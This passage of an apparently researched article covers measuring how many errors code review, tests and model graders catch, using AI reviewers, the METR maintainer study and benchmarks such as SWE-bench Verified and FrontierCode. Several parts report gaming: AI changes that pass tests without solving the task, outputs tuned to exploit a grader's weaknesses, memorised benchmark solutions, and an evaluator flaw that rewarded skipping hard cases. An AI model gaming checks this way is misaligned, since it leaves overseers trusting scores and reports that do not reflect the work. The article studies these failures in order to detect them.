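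Weighting also changes the break-even coverage. If every error counts equally, this team could stop slow review altogether, since 73% is more than 56.5%. The calculation by loss assumes that, within each severity level, slow review catches the same share of the errors the fast check missed as it does of all errors. With coverage c₁, the loss is then 4,680 − 3,249c₁, which falls to the old level of 1,905 only when the team reviews 85% of the items. If the two checks tend to catch the same errors within each severity level, the team has to review more.

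Littlewood and colleagues similarly weight faults by how often each one makes the program fail in use. Their rule about difficulty also holds for the weighted figures, but weighting can change which method is better, because a method that is good at finding faults that rarely cause failures may be poor at finding those that often do.

In practice, whether a fast check misses the most harmful errors depends on the check. Tests of whether code works often miss security holes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of agent-written code that worked correctly. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages and found that their code usually did what the task asked but was rarely secure. Its instructions described what the software should do and left the agent to notice the security risk, as an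 ordinary user's request would.

AI reviewers, by contrast, can be better at catching severe defects than milder ones. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones, although two smaller open models showed no clear difference. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were better than humans at catching severe bugs but worse at catching code that would be hard to maintain. Weighting errors by the harm they cause may therefore strengthen the case for replacing human readers with an AI reviewer while weakening the case for replacing them with functional tests. A team needs separate detection rates for each level of severity to know which effect applies to its own check.

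### When the amount of work grows

A detection rate is a proportion, so it can stay the same while the number of undetected errors rises. If a team produces three times as much work with the same error and detection rates, three times as many errors go undetected.

In practice the detection rate is likely to fall as well, because the number of reviewers rarely triples. Suppose the team in the first example triples its output but has no more time for reading, so coverage drops from 100% to 33%. With the tests in place, it catches 57% of errors and lets 130 of 300 through, compared with 40 of 100 before. To keep the number at 40, it would have to catch 87% of errors, which is more than the tests and a full reading catch together.

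Some organisations have grown by much more than that. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If errors per line stayed the same, a company that used to catch 60% of its errors would have to catch 95% to keep the number of missed errors level. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by then.

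The error rate may change, though. If AI-written code has a third as many errors per change, a team can triple its output at the same detection rate without letting more errors through. Whether to count escaped errors per change or in total depends on the decision being made. Errors per change show whether the work is getting better or worse, while the total determines how much damage users suffer and how much repair work the team has.

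### What happens when researchers remove one check

Most organisations cannot observe D₁ directly, because nobody has counted the errors that escape. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) got closer by removing automated checks one at a time and comparing the results with those of the full set.

Their task was autoformalization, translating an ordinary mathematical statement or argument into a formal language that a computer can check. A model writes a draft, which then goes through eight checks for faults. Four use error reports from a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal mathematics. These checks cover problems such as bad syntax or mismatched types, where a formula treats one kind of mathematical object as another. The other four rely mainly on a model grader to assess, for example, whether each formal statement means the same as the original sentence.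 If a draft fails any check, the model revises it, up to five times, stopping as soon as a draft passes all eight.

On ProofNet, a set of 182 undergraduate mathematics problems, 81.0% of final outputs passed all eight checks. When the researchers removed the type check, the pass rate rose to 87.4% on the remaining seven, but only 66.3% of outputs would have passed all eight. The share of problems whose final output was wrong but passed every check in use rose from 9.0% to 28.4%.

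The remaining checks hid the loss in two ways. They were not designed to detect type errors, so an output whose only fault was a type error passed. Passing also ended the revisions, so the model left in mistakes that it would otherwise have corrected. The share of problems with an output that both passed and was correct fell from 72% to 59%, while the pass rate rose by six points. A team looking only at the pass rate would have concluded that dropping the type check was a good idea.

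The results for other checks varied:

| Check removed (ProofNet) | Passed the remaining checks | Passed but were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 9.0% |
| Types | 87.4% | 28.4% |
| Chain of reasoning | 88.8% | 30.4% |
| Meaning of each statement | 88.1% | 15.2% |
| Syntax | 83.7% | 15.0% |
| Every claim in the source is present | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Every symbol has a source | 81.1% | 8.6% |

Removing the check on symbols changed almost nothing, because that check hardly ever found a fault, so its u in the formula was close to zero. The pass rate alone would not have identified it as the safe one to drop, because the pass rate rose or held steady whichever check the researchers removed. It rose most when they removed the check whose loss did the most damage.

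All eight checks were automated, so the experiment does not measure what happens when a team cuts human review. The same thing can happen there, though, because tests miss faults that only a reader would notice. The figures for wrong outputs depend partly on a separate model grader. In a small sample that people checked by hand, the grader missed about 72% of the ProofNet translations that changed the meaning, so the true figures are probably higher. The result for type errors is more reliable because the proof assistant detects them mechanically.

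The study also found an exception to the rule that adding a check can't do harm by itself. The rule assumes that a false alarm leaves good work unchanged, but here a false alarm sent a correct draft back for revision, and the model could make it wrong. On e-SNLI, a set of 100 everyday arguments, at least one check rejected a correct first draft on 32.3% of problems, and 3.7% went from a correct draft to a wrong final output. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed series of drafts, an added check can raise the share of wrong outputs that pass by no more than the share of problems on which it rejects a correct output that would otherwise have been final. When they removed the reasoning check on e-SNLI, which had rejected many correct drafts there, the share of outputs that were accurate and accepted by the proof assistant rose from 63.3% to 66.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

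## Measuring what the slow review catches

To judge whether replacing slow review did harm, a team needs a baseline, D₀, which is the share of errors that slow review caught on its own. The team can only measure D₀ properly while slow review is still running.

The figures that most teams already have, such as comment counts, are poor substitutes for measuring what a review catches. In the ChatGPT experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, reviews that started from the model's draft listed 11.8 issues on average, against 7.7 for reviews written from scratch. Counting comments would have suggested a large improvement, but both kinds of review found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Developers' confidence was no better as a guide. They rated it at 3.8 out of 5 when the draft listed every planted issue, and at 3.5 when they worked from scratch and typically missed half of the issues.

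A team that has already cut its slow review can rerun it on a sample of work, using reviewers who have not seen the automated results. This shows what the slow review would catch now, which may be less than it used to if the reviewers are out of practice.

### Planting known errors

The simplest measurement is to put errors into the work and count how many the reviewers find.

1. Collect errors that escaped in the past and write new ones like them, noting how serious each would be.
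2. Put each error into an otherwise ordinary change and run the fast check on it.
3. Send all the changes through normal review, including those that failed the fast check. Reviewers should know that some changes contain planted errors, but not which.
4. Count an error as found only if the reviewer identifies it. Rejecting the change for another reason doesn't count.
5. Remove every planted error before the change merges.

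The share of all planted errors that reviewers find estimates s, and the share they find among those that passed the fast check estimates u. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high, because people look harder when they know about the test.

The estimates are also imprecise. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 46% to 72%. If they find 120 of 200, it runs from 53% to 67%. Even with that narrower range, the break-even coverage in the earlier example, where tests catch 50% of errors and readers catch 40% of the rest, could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. A test of this size can show that a review catches almost nothing, but it can't settle a close comparison.

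Repeating a test on the same few errors adds little information. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several versions of an AI reviewer three times each on the same eight cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.017). But runs on the same case tend to succeed or fail together, and after correcting for this, Kwon got p = 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Kwon concluded that the test needed 12 to 25 cases rather than more runs on the same eight.

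How many errors a review catches depends heavily on how hard they are to find. A model tested at Ericsson found the bugs in all 15 code snippets it was given, but *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes those bugs as relatively easy to catch. To avoid easy bugs, the designers of the ChatGPT experiment left out those that crash the program and followed a published classification of what reviewers find in practice. One of their bugs converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Without a complete draft to start from, developers found every planted issue in only 12 of 48 reviews.

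### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Planted errors are artificial, and a team may not think to plant the kind its reviewers miss. *Capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many real errors are left.

Suppose reviewers A and B read the same changes separately. A finds 30 errors and B finds 24, with 12 in common. B has therefore found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B is just as good at finding the errors that A missed, B's 24 errors are also 40% of the total:

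Total = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 errors, so they missed an estimated 18. A's detection rate is 50%, B's is 40% and their combined rate is 70%.

As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out, the estimate needs only three counts: the errors only A found (18), those only B found (12) and those both found (12). The team first has to remove false alarms, which usually appear on only one list and inflate the total. It also has to decide what counts as the same error, because the overlap strongly affects the estimate. If A and B had shared 9 errors instead of 12, the estimated total would be 80, and with 15 it would be 48.

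The method assumes independence, meaning that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it. Reviewers who read each other's comments break this assumption, but so do reviewers who never speak, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. Both reviewers then find the easy errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the review seems to catch a larger share of the errors than it does.

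This bias can be severe. In the earlier example of 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, the two checks each find 50, with 41 in common, so together they find 59. The formula estimates a total of 61, which implies that they missed 2 errors, but they actually missed 41. The 1,000 bugs that Yang and colleagues collected show the same bias in real data. Human reviewers caught 500 and the best AI reviewer caught 719, with 398 in common. The formula estimates that 82 bugs escaped both reviewers, but the actual number was 179.

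If the reviewers look for different things, such as security and readability, their findings overlap too little and the estimate of missed errors is too high. But when both reviewers do the same job, a team should treat the estimate as a minimum.

More reviewers make it possible to relax the assumption. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of the model, which differ in whether some errors are harder to find than others and whether some reviewers are better than others. The two-reviewer formula allows for differences between reviewers but not for differences in how hard errors are to find. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, which most teams could manage only on a small sample.

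### The argument that human review is no longer worth keeping

A team might doubt that its human review is worth measuring. Monperrus argued in June 2026 that coding agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge by explaining any change on request. An agent can consult the whole file, the test suite and the history of each function, then fix what it finds and run the tests again.

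Monperrus calls the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must review it, "a dead end" for two reasons. Human review doesn't assure quality, because errors in agents' long, plausible changes are hard to spot by reading, and it doesn't scale as agents write more code. Monperrus would have an independent agent review routine changes and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and code that a named person must legally answer for.

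The paper presents no new experiment, so its claim that people catch few deep errors rests on earlier studies, mainly two from Microsoft. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 developers review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. In each surveyed group, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for review, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned small slips in logic. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a two-page summary of a talk, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported that about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

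Both figures are shares of comments, so they don't measure what fraction of defects reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments, 14 of which each identify a different defect. They caught 70% of the defects if the code had 20, and 7% if it had 200. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes this objection to the 2015 paper. It also cites an older book's estimate that a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing each day, if they read slowly enough.

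Monperrus also cites the 2015 paper for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, but that paper predates coding agents. The later finding that reviewers leave fewer comments on agents' code as they gain experience is more relevant, though it doesn't show that they miss more problems.

A longer version of Monperrus's paper cites *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), in which McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after four releases of three open-source projects. They compared parts of the code that had received more and less review, controlling for size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. Low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects in a part, but coverage helped to explain defects in only two of the four releases. Low participation, such as authors approving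 their own changes, was associated with up to five extra.

In one release of Qt, a software framework, 90% of all parts had full review coverage, and so did 87% of the defective parts. This supports Monperrus's view that a formal approval is worth little by itself. The Qt study does suggest that attentive review helps, but it can't prove this, because careful teams may both review more and write better code. The study also counted every defect equally.

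### How people and AI reviewers compare on known errors

Monperrus's evidence that agents can review well is also indirect. Much of it comes from benchmarks that measure how often agents fix bugs somebody has already described, which is a different task from noticing them. In the longer version, Monperrus lists comparing agents directly with people on known defects as future work, and proposes planted errors and escaped errors as the measures.

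Recent comparisons partly measure what slow review catches. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) took 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested on 179 pull requests and asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo, already an old model when the study appeared, to review the same files. The model found 10% of the improvements. It also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the reviewers had written, and the researchers judged about 40% of a sample of 292 to be meaningful. Capture-recapture would put the total number of issues in the thousands, because the reviewers and the model mostly noticed different ones.

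Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested current models on real mistakes made by agents. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The researchers ran stronger tests and checked every label, classing 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 33% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 55% at high. Haiku, the smallest model, rejected 22% at low and 49% at high. Most rejections named the defect, and across all models and settings only 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches were false alarms. For 32 of the wrong patches, the stronger tests may have required more than the task did, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

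| Study | Known errors | People found | AI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* | 48 issues planted in 12 small programs | 50% (median) | 42% (average), GPT-4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 real bugs | 50%, by design | 71.9%, Claude Opus 5 |
| Crupi and colleagues | 447 improvements that people had suggested | 100%, by design | 10%, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 wrong patches that had passed tests | Not measured | 22% to 55%, Claude 5.5 models |

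In two of these studies, the way errors were chosen determined the human detection rate, and a third had no human reviewers. Only the 2024 experiment measured people and a model independently on the same errors, and that model is long out of date. A team therefore can't rely on the literature for its own reviewers' detection rate.

The share of Django patches that the models rejected still gives an estimate of u for an AI reviewer working behind a test suite, because those patches had already passed tests. If tests catch 50% of errors and such a reviewer reads every change, the two together catch between 61% and 78%, compared with 60% for the human readers alone in the earlier example. An Opus review in this study cost about nine cents on average, so Monperrus's case for replacing human review is strong where human review is no better than an Opus review.

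### Rare errors and shared errors

An average detection rate is a poor measure of how well a review catches rare but serious errors. Only 5 of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about security, but they may have mattered more than all the comments on style. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and catches one serious error in every 2,000 changes. Reviewers then read for about 333 hours per serious error caught, which is justified if the error would expose every customer's data but not if it would take a day to fix.

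Monperrus's exception for high-risk changes deals with this if the team can recognise those changes in advance. A team can test whether it can by planting serious errors in changes its rules classify as routine and seeing whether anything catches them.

Review is also weaker when the reviewing agent has the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models reviewed Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. The researchers then planted five bugs that were recognisable only to someone who knew the business rules behind the code, and tested four models from three companies without giving them those rules. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family. A reviewer from another family may therefore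 catch some of what the writer's family misses, but no model can reliably check code against a rule it hasn't been given.

Monperrus recommends requiring several agents, potentially based on different models, to agree before a change merges. This helps less than the number of agents suggests, since Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding a human reviewer may help more. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), none of the eight known defects was found by both the human reviewer and the AI reviews. The AI reviews concentrated on security and whether the code ran correctly, while only the human noticed a cut-off document and placeholder commands that could not run. Eight defects are too few to estimate a rate, but a team can run the same comparison on errors that got past its own checks. Errors its agents really made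 are better for this than invented ones, which may not reflect the agents' blind spots.

### What review does besides finding errors

Neither planted errors nor capture-recapture measures what reviewers learn. Sixteen of the 17 developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for review, but only 12 of the 570 comments were explicitly about passing on knowledge. Programmers also valued knowing what colleagues were changing and having more than one person who understood each part of the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) gives these benefits as a reason not to automate review completely. Monperrus answers that agents can explain code better than a busy colleague, but accepts that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

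This knowledge also affects how many errors people catch later. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the third review of it. The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed expect shallow review to have the reverse effect, leaving people less able to review the same code in future. This is opinion, but if it is right, u will fall after a team cuts its review, even on the changes that people still read. The team should therefore repeat the planted-error test some months later instead of relying on the original figure.

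## Measuring the errors a fast check passes

The break-even formula also requires f, the share of all errors that the fast check catches. Estimates of f from most teams' records are too high, because engineers investigate the changes that fail the tests and merge many of the others unread. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Patients with a positive screening test usually get a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy, but few patients with a negative test do. As a result, the hospital's records contain most of the cases the test found and hardly any it missed.

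Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 300 are wrong. The tests reject 180 of the wrong changes and 20 good ones. Engineers examine all 200 rejected changes but only a random sample of 40 from the 800 that passed. They find errors in 6 of those 40.

| | Changes | Reviewed | Found to be wrong | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the tests | 200 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Passed by the tests | 800 | 40 | 6 | 120 |
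| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 186 | 300 |

The tests caught 180 wrong changes, and the engineers found 6 more among the passing changes they reviewed. They reviewed only one in 20 of the passing changes, so the tests probably missed about 120 errors in total. That means the tests caught 180 of about 300 wrong changes, or about 60%. Counting only the 186 known errors would give 97%. If the engineers had reviewed no passing changes, the same calculation would give 100% for any test suite, however weak.

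The same bias makes the tests look too strict. The tests rejected 20 of the 700 good changes, or about 3%. But the engineers have seen only 54 of the good changes, including all 20 that were rejected, so the tests seem to reject 37%. A team that relaxed its tests because of the 37% figure would let more errors through to fix a minor problem.

A sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate. With 6 errors in 40, the 95% confidence interval for the share of passing changes that are wrong runs from about 7% to 29%. That implies between 56 and 233 false passes and a detection rate between 44% and 76%. This range rules out a detection rate of 97%, but it is too wide to determine how much slow review the team needs. If full review used to catch 60% of errors and would catch 40% of those the tests miss, the break-even coverage could be anywhere from zero to more than 70%.

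### Correcting for changes that nobody reviewed

Scaling up the 6 errors is a simple case of a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 for diagnostic tests. It needs three shares: r, the share of changes that the tests reject; a, the share of rejected changes that are wrong; and b, the share of passing changes that are wrong. The detection rate is then

f = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

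In the example, r is 0.20, a is 0.90 and b is 0.15, so f is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12), or 60%. The team knows r from its test records and estimates a and b from the changes that engineers reviewed. It can review very different proportions of the two groups without biasing the result.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the engineers' choice of what to review is unrelated to which changes are wrong. A random choice ensures this, but engineers often pick the passing changes that worry them. Suppose all 40 had come from the 200 largest passing changes. The 6 errors would suggest about 30 errors among those 200, but would provide no estimate for the other 600. Scaling up to all 800 would probably exaggerate the number of false passes, since large changes tend to contain more errors. A team that reviews some changes of each size can apply the correction to each size separately and add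 up the estimated errors.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the result. If the engineers spot only half of the errors in passing changes, the 6 they found represent 240 false passes, and the tests' detection rate falls to 43%. If they spot every error but also wrongly mark 5% of the good changes as faulty, the scaled-up estimate will include about 34 false passes that don't exist. A planted-error test measures how often reviewers miss errors. To measure how often they reject good changes, a team can give them changes that it already knows are good.

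### Correcting a model grader's score

A model grader accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones, so the share it rejects is usually not the share that is wrong. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for the equivalent medical problem, which is to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the grader rejects a share f of wrong outputs and a share g of good ones, and w is the share of outputs that are really wrong, then the total share it rejects is

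r = fw + g(1 − w)

Solving for w gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

w = (r − g) / (f − g)

Suppose a grader performs like the tests in the example, so f is 60% and g is about 2.9%. When it rejects 20% of outputs, the formula correctly gives the result that 30% of outputs are wrong. If it rejects 12% of the next batch, the formula gives 16% without anyone having to read that batch. This is a good argument for model graders, since a team can measure f and g once on outputs that experts have also judged, then estimate the quality of much larger batches.

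However, the estimate depends on accurate values of f and g. A team that used the biased 97% for f would conclude that 18% of the first batch was wrong instead of 30%. The formula also magnifies errors in the rejection rate, especially when the grader is poor at telling good outputs from bad. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.75 points in the estimate for the grader above, and five points for a grader that rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 40% of good ones.

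Both rates can also change after the team has measured them. A grader may be more lenient towards one model's mistakes than another's, and developers who optimise against it can produce outputs that exploit its weaknesses. If the formula gives a negative answer, the grader's overall rejection rate is lower than its measured error rate on good outputs. That can happen by chance in a small batch, but if it happens in a large one, the team should measure f and g again.

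### What maintainers found in changes that passed

The maintainer study that METR published in March 2026 avoided the usual bias by reviewing mostly changes that had passed. Of its 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and 31 had failed. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The other two worked on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and pytest, a tool for running tests. Five models wrote the changes, attempting 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

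The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, although they could sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered the original fix. They accepted or rejected each change, gave their main reason for any rejection, and rated how close the change was to being ready to merge. METR assumed the maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

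METR then compared the share of attempts that passed the tests with the share that maintainers would merge. The tests' figure was 34.9 percentage points higher. But the maintainers had accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided their acceptance rate for AI-written changes by 0.68. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps together imply roughly these figures:

| Out of 100 attempts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
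|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58 | 58 |
| Fit to merge, according to maintainers | 23 | 33 |
| Passed but not fit to merge | 35 | 24 |

After the adjustment, about 42% of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge, which METR describes as roughly half. The tests rejected 42 of the 67 unfit attempts. Someone who examined only the rejected attempts would have missed the other 25 or so.

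The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 human-written changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. Dividing by 0.68 is also equivalent to using the Rogan–Gladen formula and assuming that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10% of bad changes, about 51% of the changes that passed were fit to merge, rather than 58%.

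To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy, METR counted a change as acceptable if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being fit to merge. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard, but the AI models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. The gap varied a lot between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

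The maintainers rejected changes that passed the automated check but did not solve the problem, broke other parts of the project or were badly written. Style does not explain the whole gap, because many of the rejections were for faults in how the code worked (The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*).

The mix of reasons maintainers rejected passing changes depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them, and their only fault was that the code was badly written. GPT-5's code was considerably less tidy than the Anthropic models' code. A correction based on one model's outputs can therefore be wrong for another's, even when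 the tests stay the same.

The gap affects benchmark-based estimates of what AI models can do. METR estimated the length of tasks that each model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very long.

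METR's study has several limits as a measure of false passes:

- Because each model had only one attempt at a task, the results understate what the models could achieve with feedback. They are still a fair test of whether passing the tests meant that a change was ready.
- The maintainers could not run the project's tests or its automated style checks. METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests and asked them not to penalise missing tests, which was generous to the models.
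- The tasks were small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to large changes.
- The models are no longer current. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but this mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when they came out.

### From SWE-bench Verified to FrontierCode

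OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems and keep 500, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task had left out.

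That comes to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. In METR's study, only one of 27 problems had a change that the tests rejected but maintainers would have merged. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's, because METR's sample was small enough to be compatible with a rate of up to about 18%, and OpenAI deliberately chose problems that its model tended to fail.

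That choice also biased OpenAI's audit in the opposite direction from usual. Auditing problems that a model keeps failing is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept incorrect work. The audit therefore gives little idea of how many false passes the benchmark produces.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination: models had seen the problems or their solutions during training. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. The code in such a case may be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model could solve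 a similar problem it had never seen.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, moved its public dashboard to the same benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

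The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is more useful for measuring false passes because it also looked for tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let an incomplete solution pass. Engineers named this as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put it at 4.1%. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and only those received the deeper review. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out any weak tests among the other 445 tasks.

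Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, paid more attention to what maintainers would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also turned their standards into criteria, some of which a solution must meet to score anything. Ordinary tests check that the code works. Other checks look for unnecessary changes and confirm that any tests the model wrote fail on the original, faulty code. A language model grades qualities such as readability.

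Before anyone used the tasks, each task's author also imitated a lazy or dishonest programmer by submitting a wrong or incomplete solution, then tightened the criteria if it passed. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, although elsewhere they use the same figure for both false passes and false failures.

One of their examples shows what ordinary tests can miss. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A test of the output would pass today because all the lines still go to the same place. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination.

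Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more of the criteria that a solution must meet. It puts particular emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Scores fell sharply, and the differences between models grew:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Fall from version 1.1, in percentage points |
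|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. The score also gives credit for desirable qualities that a maintainer would not insist on, so it does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes. The tasks became harder and the marking stricter between versions of the test, so the drop in scores does not measure false passes in the older version.

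Writing the new tasks also showed that accepted human work can be flawed. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in a project's published code.

FrontierCode is still a fast check, even though building it took a lot of slow review. Its model grader can make mistakes, and it can't catch problems that no maintainer thought to write a criterion for. To find out how much it misses, maintainers would have to judge a random sample of the solutions that pass, as they did in METR's exercise. This is harder for outsiders to arrange because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

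### An evaluator that passed all its own tests

Developers usually rely on automated tests to find errors in the software that runs an evaluation. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a case where passing those tests was misleading. The software was designed to evaluate AI agents that help banks check their credit-scoring models. It gives an agent invented cases, some with planted faults, and credits the agent only for detecting faults that the bank's ordinary automated tests miss.

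This rule prevents an agent from getting credit for faults that the ordinary tests already found. To test it, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote a simple program that only repeated those tests' findings. By the usual measure, the program found three of the five planted faults. The stricter measure counts only the two faults that the tests had missed, and the program found neither.

Three earlier versions of the evaluation software passed all of their own checks (15 out of 15, 41 out of 41 and 62 out of 62) but contained nine defects between them. One version was supposed to compare a bank's credit-scoring program with a reference version, but it never ran the bank's program, so every comparison passed. Another marked any answer in the right format as correct, whatever it said. A third defect made the software silently repair case files that somebody had tampered with instead of reporting them.

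The defect in the last of these versions resembled verification bias. The software left missing and invalid answers out of its calculations. If an agent found one of two faults and gave an unusable answer about the other, the software reported a miss rate of 0% instead of 50%. An agent could therefore have improved its score by failing to answer the hard cases. The current version counts a missing answer as a missed fault.

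Ahmadi Achachlouei found the defects by reviewing the design with help from AI, after the automated checks had passed, and then built 16 deliberately broken copies of the software, each recreating one of the old defects. The current set of 64 checks rejects all 16, but three got through until Ahmadi Achachlouei added checks aimed specifically at them. This is good evidence that the old defects will not return unnoticed. It can't show what share of unknown defects the checks would catch, because Ahmadi Achachlouei already knew what the checks had to find.

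The software still misses some known faults. It searches its case files for wording that might give away the answer, but three rephrased hints, including a mention of a "superseded parameter table", passed all 64 checks. The system is small and artificial, and no real AI agent has yet taken the test, so this case doesn't show how common such defects are. But it does mean that a team estimating f should read some of the evaluator's verdicts alongside the outputs it judged, and give it a few outputs that are certainly wrong to confirm that it rejects them.

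## Re-testing a fast check after models have been optimised to pass it

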